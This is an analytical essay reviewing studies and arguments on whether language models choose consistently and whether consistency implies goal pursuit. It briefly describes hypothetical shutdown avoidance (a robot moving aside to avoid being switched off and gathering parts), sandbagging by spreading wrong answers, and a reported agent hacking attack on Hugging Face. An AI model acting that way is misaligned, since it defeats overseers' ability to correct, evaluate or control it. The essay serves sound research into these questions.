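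Expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because it also covers lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of lotteries, such as a coin flip for $100, directly from models' choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

They also trained a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the probe predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the activations contain information about utility, but probing alone cannot show that the model uses it to choose.

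These results fit the prediction that more capable models are more consistent. They are weaker support for the money-pump explanation, because nobody was trading with these models or penalising them for cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. The money-pump argument gives no reason to expect this resemblance, since it allows any consistent preferences. Larger models may be better at learning what people generally write about asteroids and poverty, and those opinions are already fairly consistent.

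### Improving one option

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices doesn't show how a model would choose if the options changed slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond to such changes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B.

The experiment started with outcomes from the earlier list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variants of each, three worse and three better, which together with the original form a ladder of seven steps. The tested model then chose between each step and each of the same 30 comparison statements in 20 trials, ten in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, a curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each step. If the model is consistent, the curve should never fall as the outcome improves.

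Here is an invented ladder about a generator, with a kayak as the comparison statement.

| Step | The generator | Times the model chose it over the kayak, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not start | 2 |
| 2 | Cuts out within minutes | 4 |
| 3 | Cuts out after an hour | 7 |
| 4 | Runs all evening with a few interruptions | 11 |
| 5 | Runs all evening without interruption | 9 |
| 6 | Runs for a week without interruption | 15 |
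| 7 | Runs for years without interruption | 18 |

The curve falls between steps 4 and 5, so it counts as a violation. In this case the preferences also form a cycle. The model usually prefers the generator with interruptions to the kayak, and the kayak to the generator without interruptions. Between the two generators, it will presumably choose the one without interruptions. A trader could therefore swap the model's generator without interruptions for the kayak, swap the kayak for the generator with interruptions, and then charge the model a penny to trade back to the first generator.

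Most violations need not create a cycle that can be exploited. If the counts at steps 4 and 5 had been 18 and 17, the curve would still fail, but the model would prefer both generators to the kayak, so there would be no cycle.

With 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, each model has 3,000 curves. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. The results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were as follows.

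| Model, smallest first | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning here means that the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, reached 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model reached with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that size alone does not make a model consistent. They warn that the models may differ in more than size, because developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones. They conjecture that distillation itself makes a model's choices more consistent.

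Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Reasoning helped less in other families. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent and that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from 71.9 to 74.0, but lowered that of Z.AI's GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7.

If capability means model size, the GPT-5.4 results are evidence against the prediction that more capable systems choose more consistently. If it includes performance on difficult tasks, as it does in the money-pump argument, reasoning is one of the main ways to increase it. Within this model family, reasoning did make choices more consistent.

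### How much to trust the ladders

A curve can fall because the ladder is faulty, so Ajayi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders, and they kept 100. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to choose the better variant in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons and put all seven variants in the intended order. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues did not drop ladders for being inconclusive, so some of the 100 probably change more than one thing at a time.

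But the models mostly agreed with the intended order when they compared two variants of the same outcome directly. GPT-5.4 Standard did so in about 99 per cent of trials. When its choices between the variants and an outside statement reverse that order, they conflict with its own direct choices as well as with the ladder's design.

The scoring rule also passes flat curves, because they never fall. A model that ignored the variants and always chose the ladder's outcome would score 100 per cent, much as Yudkowsky's rock can't be money-pumped because it has no preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and its average curve was notably flat. Ajayi and colleagues could detect a rising trend in only 58 per cent of its curves, the lowest figure for any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but 86.1 per cent of its curves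 had a rising trend.

Flat curves may be reasonable, since no improvement to a generator should make someone choose it over a cure for cancer. But they mean that the score depends on both how rarely a model reverses itself and how rarely the variants affect its choice at all. A model whose choices respond to every small improvement has more opportunities to fail.

Two further figures suggest that most failures are local dips. On average, the closest steadily rising or falling curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the observed curve. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. Including the step of the ladder significantly improved the predictions for 95 per cent of the combinations of ladder and language model.

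I would expect both sets of results from a system that ranks very different outcomes consistently but is unreliable when outcomes are similar. Mazeika and colleagues drew triples from a wide range of outcomes, while the ladders concentrate on neighbouring ones. The two groups also tested different models. The earlier group's models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and a trend over that range could easily flatten out among the larger models.

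Ajayi and colleagues also found that consistency varied by subject. Without reasoning, average consistency was 68 per cent on life and species and 40 per cent on religion. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But the religion category contains one ladder and life and species contains four, so this is only a lead for further work.

### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

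Inconsistent answers may be random noise. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee will sometimes pick coffee, and the utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined whether such noise can account for the inconsistencies.

They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70 per cent of trials, and B over C in 80 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C in at least 80 per cent. In symbols, whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half,

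p(A,C) ≥ max( p(A,B), p(B,C) ).

If each option has a fixed score, every answer adds the same kind of random noise to the scores, and A scores at least as high as B, then the model should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses B over C. A model that chose A over C 60 per cent of the time, but B over C more often than that, would break this condition without creating a cycle, because it would still usually prefer A to C.

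Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. For each model and task they measured how far the choices fell short of the condition. In nearly all cases the shortfall was larger than one ranking plus noise would produce by chance. The excess remained when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

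In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. It then strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Their test excludes less than they claim. They state that all models with a noisy score for each option, including the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This holds only if the noise is the same for every option, and Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. Suppose that A has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have averages of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. The model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent, and A over C only 69 per cent. The condition fails, although there is one ranking and one utility function. Unequal noise still can't produce a cycle of majority choices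 like the one with the athlete, so some of the violations are evidence against a single utility function, whether the noise is equal or unequal.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that a different one may decide each answer. In the simplest case there are three equally likely rankings:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

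Two of the three rankings put A over B, two put B over C, and two put C over A. Each ranking is transitive, but the model as a whole has a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. Chawla and colleagues call their picture of a language model a "parliament of thoughts".

One study estimated how many rankings are needed to account for each model's choices, weighting each ranking by how often it seems to decide. On moral dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The method allowed at most five rankings and worked well on artificial data for up to four, so 4.89 means little more than "many". The estimates showed no simple trend with model size. Gemma 4 31B needed fewer rankings than the smaller Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas, but more on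 jokes (3.12 against 1.00).

Adding rankings always improves the fit to the data, so Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and tried to predict the model's choices on them. Several rankings predicted these choices at least as well as one did in most cases, and the gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

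### Whether this is a committee

Wentworth argued earlier that an agent that can't be money-pumped may behave like a committee in which each member has a utility function and a veto. The parliament that Chawla and colleagues describe also has several members with consistent preferences, but for each choice, one member is drawn at random and decides alone.

Evidence that language models choose like a committee with several rankings doesn't show that they avoid money pumps, because that depends on how the committee decides. If its members hold the three rankings above and each has a veto, the committee keeps whatever it has, since one member objects to every trade around the cycle. If a randomly drawn member decides each time, the committee accepts each trade with a probability of two thirds. It then goes all the way around the cycle, paying at every step, with a probability of 8 in 27, or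 about 30 per cent.

A model might also keep one ranking for a whole conversation. It would then be consistent within that conversation, and a trader would have to deal with it in several conversations to make a profit. Data on single choices can't distinguish this from a new draw for each answer. Testing for vetoes would require giving the model something and then offering a trade, because a forced choice between A and B doesn't let the model keep what it has.

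### Testing the axioms on models that reason

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models against all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied them. Models that reason before answering scored consistently higher than models that don't, across several families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic studies is ungrounded.

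They then examined how a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, makes choices about money. When offered a sure sum or a gamble, it switched sharply from one to the other at about the point where the gamble's average payout equalled the sure sum. Its utility for money was nearly linear, so it came close to maximising its expected winnings, although the prompt did not include an instruction to do so.

This closely matches the theory, but the reason may be that training on mathematics teaches models to work out the average payout of a gamble with stated odds. Questions about religion or personal freedom have no answer that can be calculated this way. The ladder results seem to show a similar pattern. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard rose from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion, though the first category has only four ladders and the second has one.

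The same Qwen model strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds, even though nothing in the prompt suggested the unknown odds were worse. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it expected the unknown odds to be unfavourable.

Its preferences were also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When they told it to act angry, it took gambles that lost money on average. It followed the axioms only modestly less well under these prompts. A model can satisfy the axioms fairly well under two prompts but have a quite different utility function under each, in which case each utility function describes the model together with its instructions.

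### Consistency of beliefs

An expected-utility maximiser needs consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. A Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, gives a way to measure how inconsistent a set of beliefs is.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to Denver having more people than Detroit, 70 per cent to Detroit having more than Louisville, and 60 per cent to Louisville having more than Denver. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on each claim, priced at the model's own probability, and each ticket pays $1 if the claim is true. The model pays $2.10 in total. At most two of the claims can be true, so it gets back at most $2 and loses at least 10 cents. This guaranteed loss measures how inconsistent the probabilities are. There would be no guaranteed loss if they added up to between 1 and 2.

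Chawla and colleagues' city and half-life tasks test belief in this sense, because they have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B was especially inconsistent about Denver. Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of the model's estimated rankings, which together carried 41 per cent of the weight, but forty-first in the ranking with the most weight. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triples.

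Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. But violating strong stochastic transitivity doesn't expose anyone to a Dutch book. If someone thinks there is a 41 per cent chance that Denver is near the top of the list and a 59 per cent chance that it is near the bottom, their probabilities for each pair of cities come from one consistent set of beliefs, but may still break the condition. A set of weighted rankings represents beliefs of this kind, so a pattern that looks like inconsistent preferences on the moral dilemmas could look like ordinary uncertainty on the cities.

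How often a model gives an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer. Someone who wants to be right and is 60 per cent sure that Denver is larger should answer "Denver" every time. A model that answers "Denver" 60 per cent of the time may be turning reasonable uncertainty into worse guesses. A proper Dutch-book measure needs the model's stated or internal probabilities.

Consistent beliefs can also be wrong. On half-lives, three of the seven models fitted a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with no knowledge of the subject settle on one uninformative ranking, while models with partial knowledge switch between several. If that is right, a model could become less consistent for a while as it learns.

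Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a different kind of belief. They gave six models a person's description of what they wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked in two ways how much that person would pay. One question was the most the person would pay for a single item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

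Suppose the model says the person would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and the rooms cost $200 and $180. The person would gain $100 from the first room and $70 from the second, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper for the two to be equally good. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much cheaper the second room would have to be, that is $20 less than its other answers imply.

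Ford and colleagues averaged over repeated answers so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They still found large and persistent disagreements, particularly between the two kinds of question, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The results concern a model's estimates of someone else's preferences. A system might have perfectly consistent preferences of its own and still be bad at estimating other people's, so the results are only indirectly relevant to the money-pump argument. They matter to developers who want to build assistants that use such estimates to shop or book travel.

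### From answers to actions

Nearly all these experiments consist of a question and a short answer, and nothing happens to the model as a result. In one example that Tak and colleagues print, a Qwen3 model is asked to choose between $20 and $30. Its reasoning includes the point that it can't receive money, and goes back and forth between taking the $30 and answering "Indifferent". Much of the reasoning is about what the question is meant to test.

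When a model is forced to choose between two options, the experimenter also has to interpret answers that may not reflect a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that on pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as an even split between the two outcomes improved the fit of the utility function. A preference gap would produce the same pattern. Testing a series of slightly improved versions of one option could distinguish the two, because a small improvement should settle the choice if the model is indifferent but may not if there is a gap.

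Some of their experiments come closer to testing how models act. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities are more than a product of the A-or-B format, although they don't predict the model's answer in a large minority of cases.

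They also wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points, such as working hard or not, makes a good ending more likely. In larger models, the utility of each starting point was closer to the average utility of its possible endings, weighted by their chances. The match was much worse when they used unrealistic chances, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

An agent also works inside long and varied contexts. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the wording and the labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. Tak and colleagues' emotional prompts had a large effect on a different model, probably because the prompts were directions on how to behave, as a working agent's instructions are.

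A direct test of the money-pump argument would give a model some goods, announce the coming offers, and let it trade and keep notes. The scores above would not predict its results well, because a model that often reverses its choices between neighbouring options could still avoid losses by following Thornley's rule of never accepting something worse than what it had turned down, while a model with few reversals could lose money if it forgot an earlier trade.

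## Whether consistent choice amounts to pursuing a goal

A language model could pass every test of consistency without pursuing any goal. Most warnings about advanced AI concern systems that do pursue a goal, and so have a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching them off. Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that proofs about consistent choice give no reason to expect such systems.

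### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose you know a system's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after any possible history of the world. Shah pointed out that you can then write down a utility function that the system maximises:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that twitches on the floor whatever happens around it is an expected-utility maximiser if its utility function gives 1 to twitching at every step, because no other behaviour could get more. The same construction works for a robot whose motors run off a random number generator. If that robot breaks down, it can be described as maximising a function that gave utility 1 to breaking down at that moment. Nobody can exploit either robot, and it's hard to say what exploiting them would mean.

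The construction needs one fix. Suppose the twitching robot would run for ten steps, but someone will switch it off after step 3 unless it uses that step to move aside. If it twitches as usual, it collects 3 points and stops. If it moved aside, it would lose the point for step 3 but collect the other nine, so the robot's actual behavior doesn't maximize its utility. One of the people who had published the construction before Shah supplied the fix, which is to assign utility 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy. Moving aside then yields 2 points, fewer than the 3 from twitching.

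The unrepaired formula describes a different and more worrying agent, one that wants to twitch as many times as possible. The two robots behave identically until somebody reaches for the switch. This one would then move aside, and it might go on to collect spare parts and lock the door.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent that chooses consistently is pursuing a goal, because it places no restriction on what the outcomes are. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, and chance plays no part, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of histories. An observer sees only one history happen and can always rank it first, whatever the agent did. Shah suggests viewing the theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. One number per outcome is enough to record a consistent agent's preferences, without listing every pair or lottery, but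 the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

Shah argued that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain a superb model of the world whose forecasts never reach its motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but he was arguing only against the claim that intelligence alone lets us infer goals. He did not dispute the separate argument that people are particularly likely to build systems with goals, and he later said that he worries about such systems. He had come to think that powerful AI might come from deep reinforcement learning, in which developers train a neural network by rewarding success, and that this made goals more likely.

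### Choices at one moment and behaviour over time

The obvious way to block the construction is to assign utilities only to states of the world, such as being in Berkeley with $100, rather than to whole histories. AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this restriction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

He began with a gap between the axioms and the behaviour they are supposed to predict. The axioms concern preferences between mutually exclusive options at a single moment, but an observer sees an agent make a series of choices over time, each from a changed position. Someone who has just won a million dollars may care less about the next prize without being inconsistent. To apply the axioms to behaviour over time, one first has to decide what the outcomes are.

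Suppose a traveller, like Omohundro's, pays to go all the way around the Bay. The traveller may simply like round trips if the outcomes are whole journeys, but has paid to be back where they started if the outcomes are states. Yudkowsky uses a similar example to illustrate incoherence, so he must have states in mind, but Ngo knew of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states.

People also don't care only about states. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No one could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole piece and would not be satisfied by playing its last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Anyone who tries to keep promises or follow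 moral rules also cares how things come about, and developers may want an AI service that limits the time and resources it uses to reach a result.

It is hard to show that an agent is inconsistent even if it cares only about states. Our traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so the final state differs slightly from the first. If you refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, the second offer differs from the first because you now remember refusing. People ignore such differences, but the axioms don't specify which ones to ignore. Broome's example of the traveller Maurice raises the same difficulty for money pumps.

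An agent's utility function may also change over time, which no theorem forbids. Ngo set this possibility aside for very capable systems, since a system that is good at achieving its goals has the most to lose if they change. On the remaining points he sided with Shah. He proposed that we stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He has since added a note saying he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherent behaviour, one for states and one for histories, are useful, though he stands by the overall argument.

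As a middle course, another participant in the debate suggested counting two histories as the same outcome if no person or machine is likely to care about the difference. Histories that differ only in the exact order of a robot's random twitches are then the same outcome, so no utility function can depend on that order. This gives the axioms some content, but that content comes from knowledge of what agents tend to care about.

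Mazeika and colleagues fixed a list of things that people care about before asking any model to choose, so a model's choices could have failed to fit a utility function over that list. Shah's construction therefore doesn't make their finding trivial. But the finding doesn't by itself show that a model pursues goals, because a model may rank outcomes consistently in its answers and do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

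### Pressure on a system that conflicts with itself

Grace accepts that a consistent agent could want to behave in any way at all. She argues that prediction depends on how likely each kind of behaviour is, and that an argument can change those odds a great deal without ruling anything out.

Grace's second point is that a system's preferences can conflict even when its behaviour looks coherent from outside. Suppose a creature called Alex twitches on the ground. An outsider can describe Alex as wanting exactly those twitches. But if the twitching results from conflicting preferences, and Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, its behaviour will change. Grace compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from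 outside, but you would expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

A more practical example is her imaginary assistant that signs its owner up for a gym. It takes a basic membership at $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $1 a week more than the basic membership cost, for morning classes its owner can't attend. One could say the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it prefers that its owner keep the money, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, as do customers choosing between it and a rival.

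Grace then guesses at where such changes lead. A system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses the same trade is likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve to one. It is unlikely to conclude that it wanted that particular sequence of trades, or to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. With a fixed rate, it wastes less and gets more of what it was after. So pressure towards consistency is, on average, also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively.

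This seems right for a system whose preferences are already about balls or money. The same guess is less alarming for a system that starts with preferences about how it acts. If reform makes its preferences less conflicted but otherwise changes them little, an assistant that tries to be honest and sometimes lapses should become more reliably honest, and that change would not make it pursue outcomes.

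Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. She observes that after hundreds of thousands of years, humans still contradict themselves on Allais's lotteries. The argument may not apply at all to a creature that has behavioral tendencies but nothing like preferences, though its makers could put some pressure on it. For example, if you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values them more on Tuesdays, the two of you have lost money together, and you will probably want to fix the inconsistency.

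A critic replied to Grace that goal-directedness still has to be defined before anyone can estimate how likely it is. The old argument used expected-utility maximisation to make the intuitive idea precise, but that description fits every agent.

### Values on the final state

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows what one gains by restricting what utilities can depend on. An agent moves through a series of states, and at each step its current state and action fully determine the next state. The agent gets value only from its state at the final time T.

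According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all the final states have the same value. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

The simplest example is a robot that can move to any room of a house at each step but always stays put. If its policy is optimal and it stays in the kitchen, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall. But a robot that starts in the hall stays there too, so the hall must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so always staying put is optimal only if every room is worth the same.

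In the general proof, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is the best value that the agent can reach from there:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1), taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach next.

In an invented case with one more step, someone can get to either the station or the airport by noon, whether they start from the office or from home. Their policy is to go to the station from the office and to the airport from home. The station leads to Leeds and the airport to Madrid, where they end the day. If the policy is optimal, the station and the airport must each be at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. Because only the final city counts, Leeds and Madrid must be equally good too. If another pair of choices links Madrid with Oslo in the same way, and there are no other cities, the policy can be optimal only for someone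 who doesn't care which city they end the day in.

A twitching robot that never leaves its room is a perfect maximiser in Shah's construction, but here it is another agent with no preference about where it ends up. The results differ only because nothing along the way has value here. Once an outsider may attach a reward to every step, any policy is optimal for some reward. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. Any field could come from some arrangement of charges, so you learn little from knowing that something is an electric field, but in a region without charges only certain fields are possible. In the same way, they say, consistency is informative about an agent that acts now for the sake of something distant.

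Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not assume that anyone is trying to cheat the agent, so they can answer the common objection that real systems won't meet a trader with a money pump.

The theorem is still a toy, as its title indicates. It involves no uncertainty, and the agent has no memory apart from the state itself. Wentworth and Lorell think that adding chance to the moves would be easy, but that the proof would fail if the agent could be unsure which state it is in, because an earlier state would no longer have a definite value. The assumption of exact optimality seems to matter less. If an agent always gets within some small amount of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice between two states shows that their values are nearly equal.

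The theorem assigns a number to every final state, so it leaves no room for preference gaps. Wentworth's earlier agent, which keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, can only be represented as valuing both equally. A policy that the theorem excludes also need not leave the agent worse off. The robot that stays in its room has lost nothing by its own standards.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* granted that agents that maximise utility over a restricted set of things may well be dangerous, but asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to be one of them. He accused defenders of switching between an unobjectionable claim, that one can represent any system as a utility maximiser, and a frightening one that they had not argued for.

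### Why a system would care about outcomes

In a 2026 reply to Shah's argument, Yudkowsky argued that developers grade AI on later results in almost any reinforcement learning environment, so strategies that run in circles get low grades. He said that evolution also selects against such strategies, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An objector can always imagine a system with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky replied that training would eliminate such a preference. He cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI concluded its own agents had likely carried out. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to manage it.

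This argument is different from the one Shah attacked, and better. Another participant in the discussion split it into two parts: something makes the system care about outcomes, and a very competent system that cares about outcomes preserves itself and gathers resources. Theorems about consistency are relevant only to the second part. Yudkowsky supports the first with a claim about how developers train their systems, which may well be true but could stop being true if developers changed their training. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that is itself pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, lists "consequentialist preferences", meaning preferences about outcomes, among three apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky.

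The participant who split the argument used a classroom example to show why the first part matters. Suppose a class of teenagers is given a pretend stock market, and none of them cares about finishing with the most pretend money. They only want the prices on the board to show their favourite numbers. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that those players would quickly run out of money, leaving the trading to whoever did care about it. That is probably true if at least one player wants to make money. Whether something similar holds for AI systems depends on what competition between them rewards, and on whether any of them are competing for the same thing.

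The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examined the shorter argument that advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser because it will avoid exploitation. He concluded that the argument fails, though he thinks its failure is instructive about how to model advanced systems. One weakness, also seen in Gustafsson's money pumps, is that competition or training can penalise only losses that actually happen. Even a sound version would establish only utility maximisation, which is the starting point of Shah's argument.

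The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability, so someone had already given them an outcome to pursue. Their success is good evidence that current systems can keep pursuing a given outcome through many steps, but weaker evidence about whether they would adopt outcomes of their own.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If training does produce systems that pursue outcomes, one might expect a system with the wrong goal to fail in the same direction every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models fail in this way or inconsistently.

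They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. For a numerical answer, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

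Suppose that two models each estimate the length of a beam ten times, and that the true length is 100 centimetres.

| | Ten answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 104 five times, 112 five times | 108 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Newer model | 99 five times, 105 five times | 102 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |

The newer model is much more accurate and its answers are less scattered, but its error incoherence is more than three times the older model's because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance. A rise in error incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model has become more erratic.

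In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4 (from Anthropic), o3-mini and o4-mini (OpenAI), and Qwen3 (Alibaba). They gave the models the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA (a set of hard science questions), repairs to real software from the SWE-Bench benchmark, and questions about safety. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve.

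On every task and with every model, error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The paper describes this as its most robust finding. The effect of model size depended on difficulty: larger models' errors were more systematic on easy tasks, but equally or more incoherent on hard ones. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

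These results agree with a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the co-authors, published in 2023. He asked experts to rank people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and, separately, by coherence, and the more intelligent ones tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey recorded the experts' impressions, whereas the newer study is at least based on measurements.

Hägele and colleagues' explanation is that a language model produces a path through a space with a very large number of dimensions, and nothing in its design directs that path towards any particular goal. Training has to make the model behave like an optimiser, and the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear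 power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

This conclusion is weakened because error incoherence is not what anyone else in this debate means by incoherence. It doesn't depend on preferences, trades or goals. A model that has learned one wrong fact and repeats it scores 0, like a scheming machine in the classic warnings, but it only has a mistaken belief. Conversely, a system that wants to fail a test without arousing suspicion would spread its wrong answers around, so its failures would look like confusion. An expected-utility maximiser that is unsure of an answer and has no reason to favour one option may also guess differently each time.

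Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between long reasoning and scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing runs on the same problem. Error incoherence rose sharply in the runs where the model had reasoned for longer than its median. The extra reasoning may still not have caused the incoherence, since a model that has got lost on a problem will probably both write more and answer more erratically.

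The same paper also reports something closer to an experiment. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning the model was allowed, through the developer's settings, its errors became slightly more coherent. If long reasoning caused the scatter, the errors should have become less coherent. The result fits better with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on made the choices of the GPT-5.4 models more consistent. The safest reading is that unusually long reasoning is a warning that the answer is unreliable, but gives little reason to expect that systems will become less purposeful as they think for longer.

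The share of variance also doesn't show which errors will do the most harm. Hägele and colleagues found, as statistical theory predicts, that combining several answers reduces the variance. But the average of many answers from the older model in the table would still be 8 centimetres out. Similarly, a small consistent bias in a model that millions of people use adds up, while scattered mistakes partly cancel. Hägele and colleagues accept that consistent pursuit of a badly chosen training target remains a danger, and they recommend more work on it. They also note that their method needs a known right answer, so it can't be used to look for goals that a model's testers don't know about.

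### What a goal-directed agent would do

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but proposed that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour can be predicted from a shorter description of its aims than of its mechanism. People who play a strong chess program cannot list the moves it will make, but they can predict the result of nearly every game by assuming that it is trying to win. The twitching robot's utility function only lists its twitches with a 1 beside each, so it is no shorter than a list of the twitches themselves.

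This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree and, in principle, measurable. It also shows why the ability to plan is not enough. Shah noted that Google Maps finds good routes but doesn't try to get anyone anywhere. One of his critics answered that Google Maps is a poor comparison because it works only inside a map that people gave it. A general system has to build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that resources are useful. But a system can know that resources are useful without acting on that knowledge.

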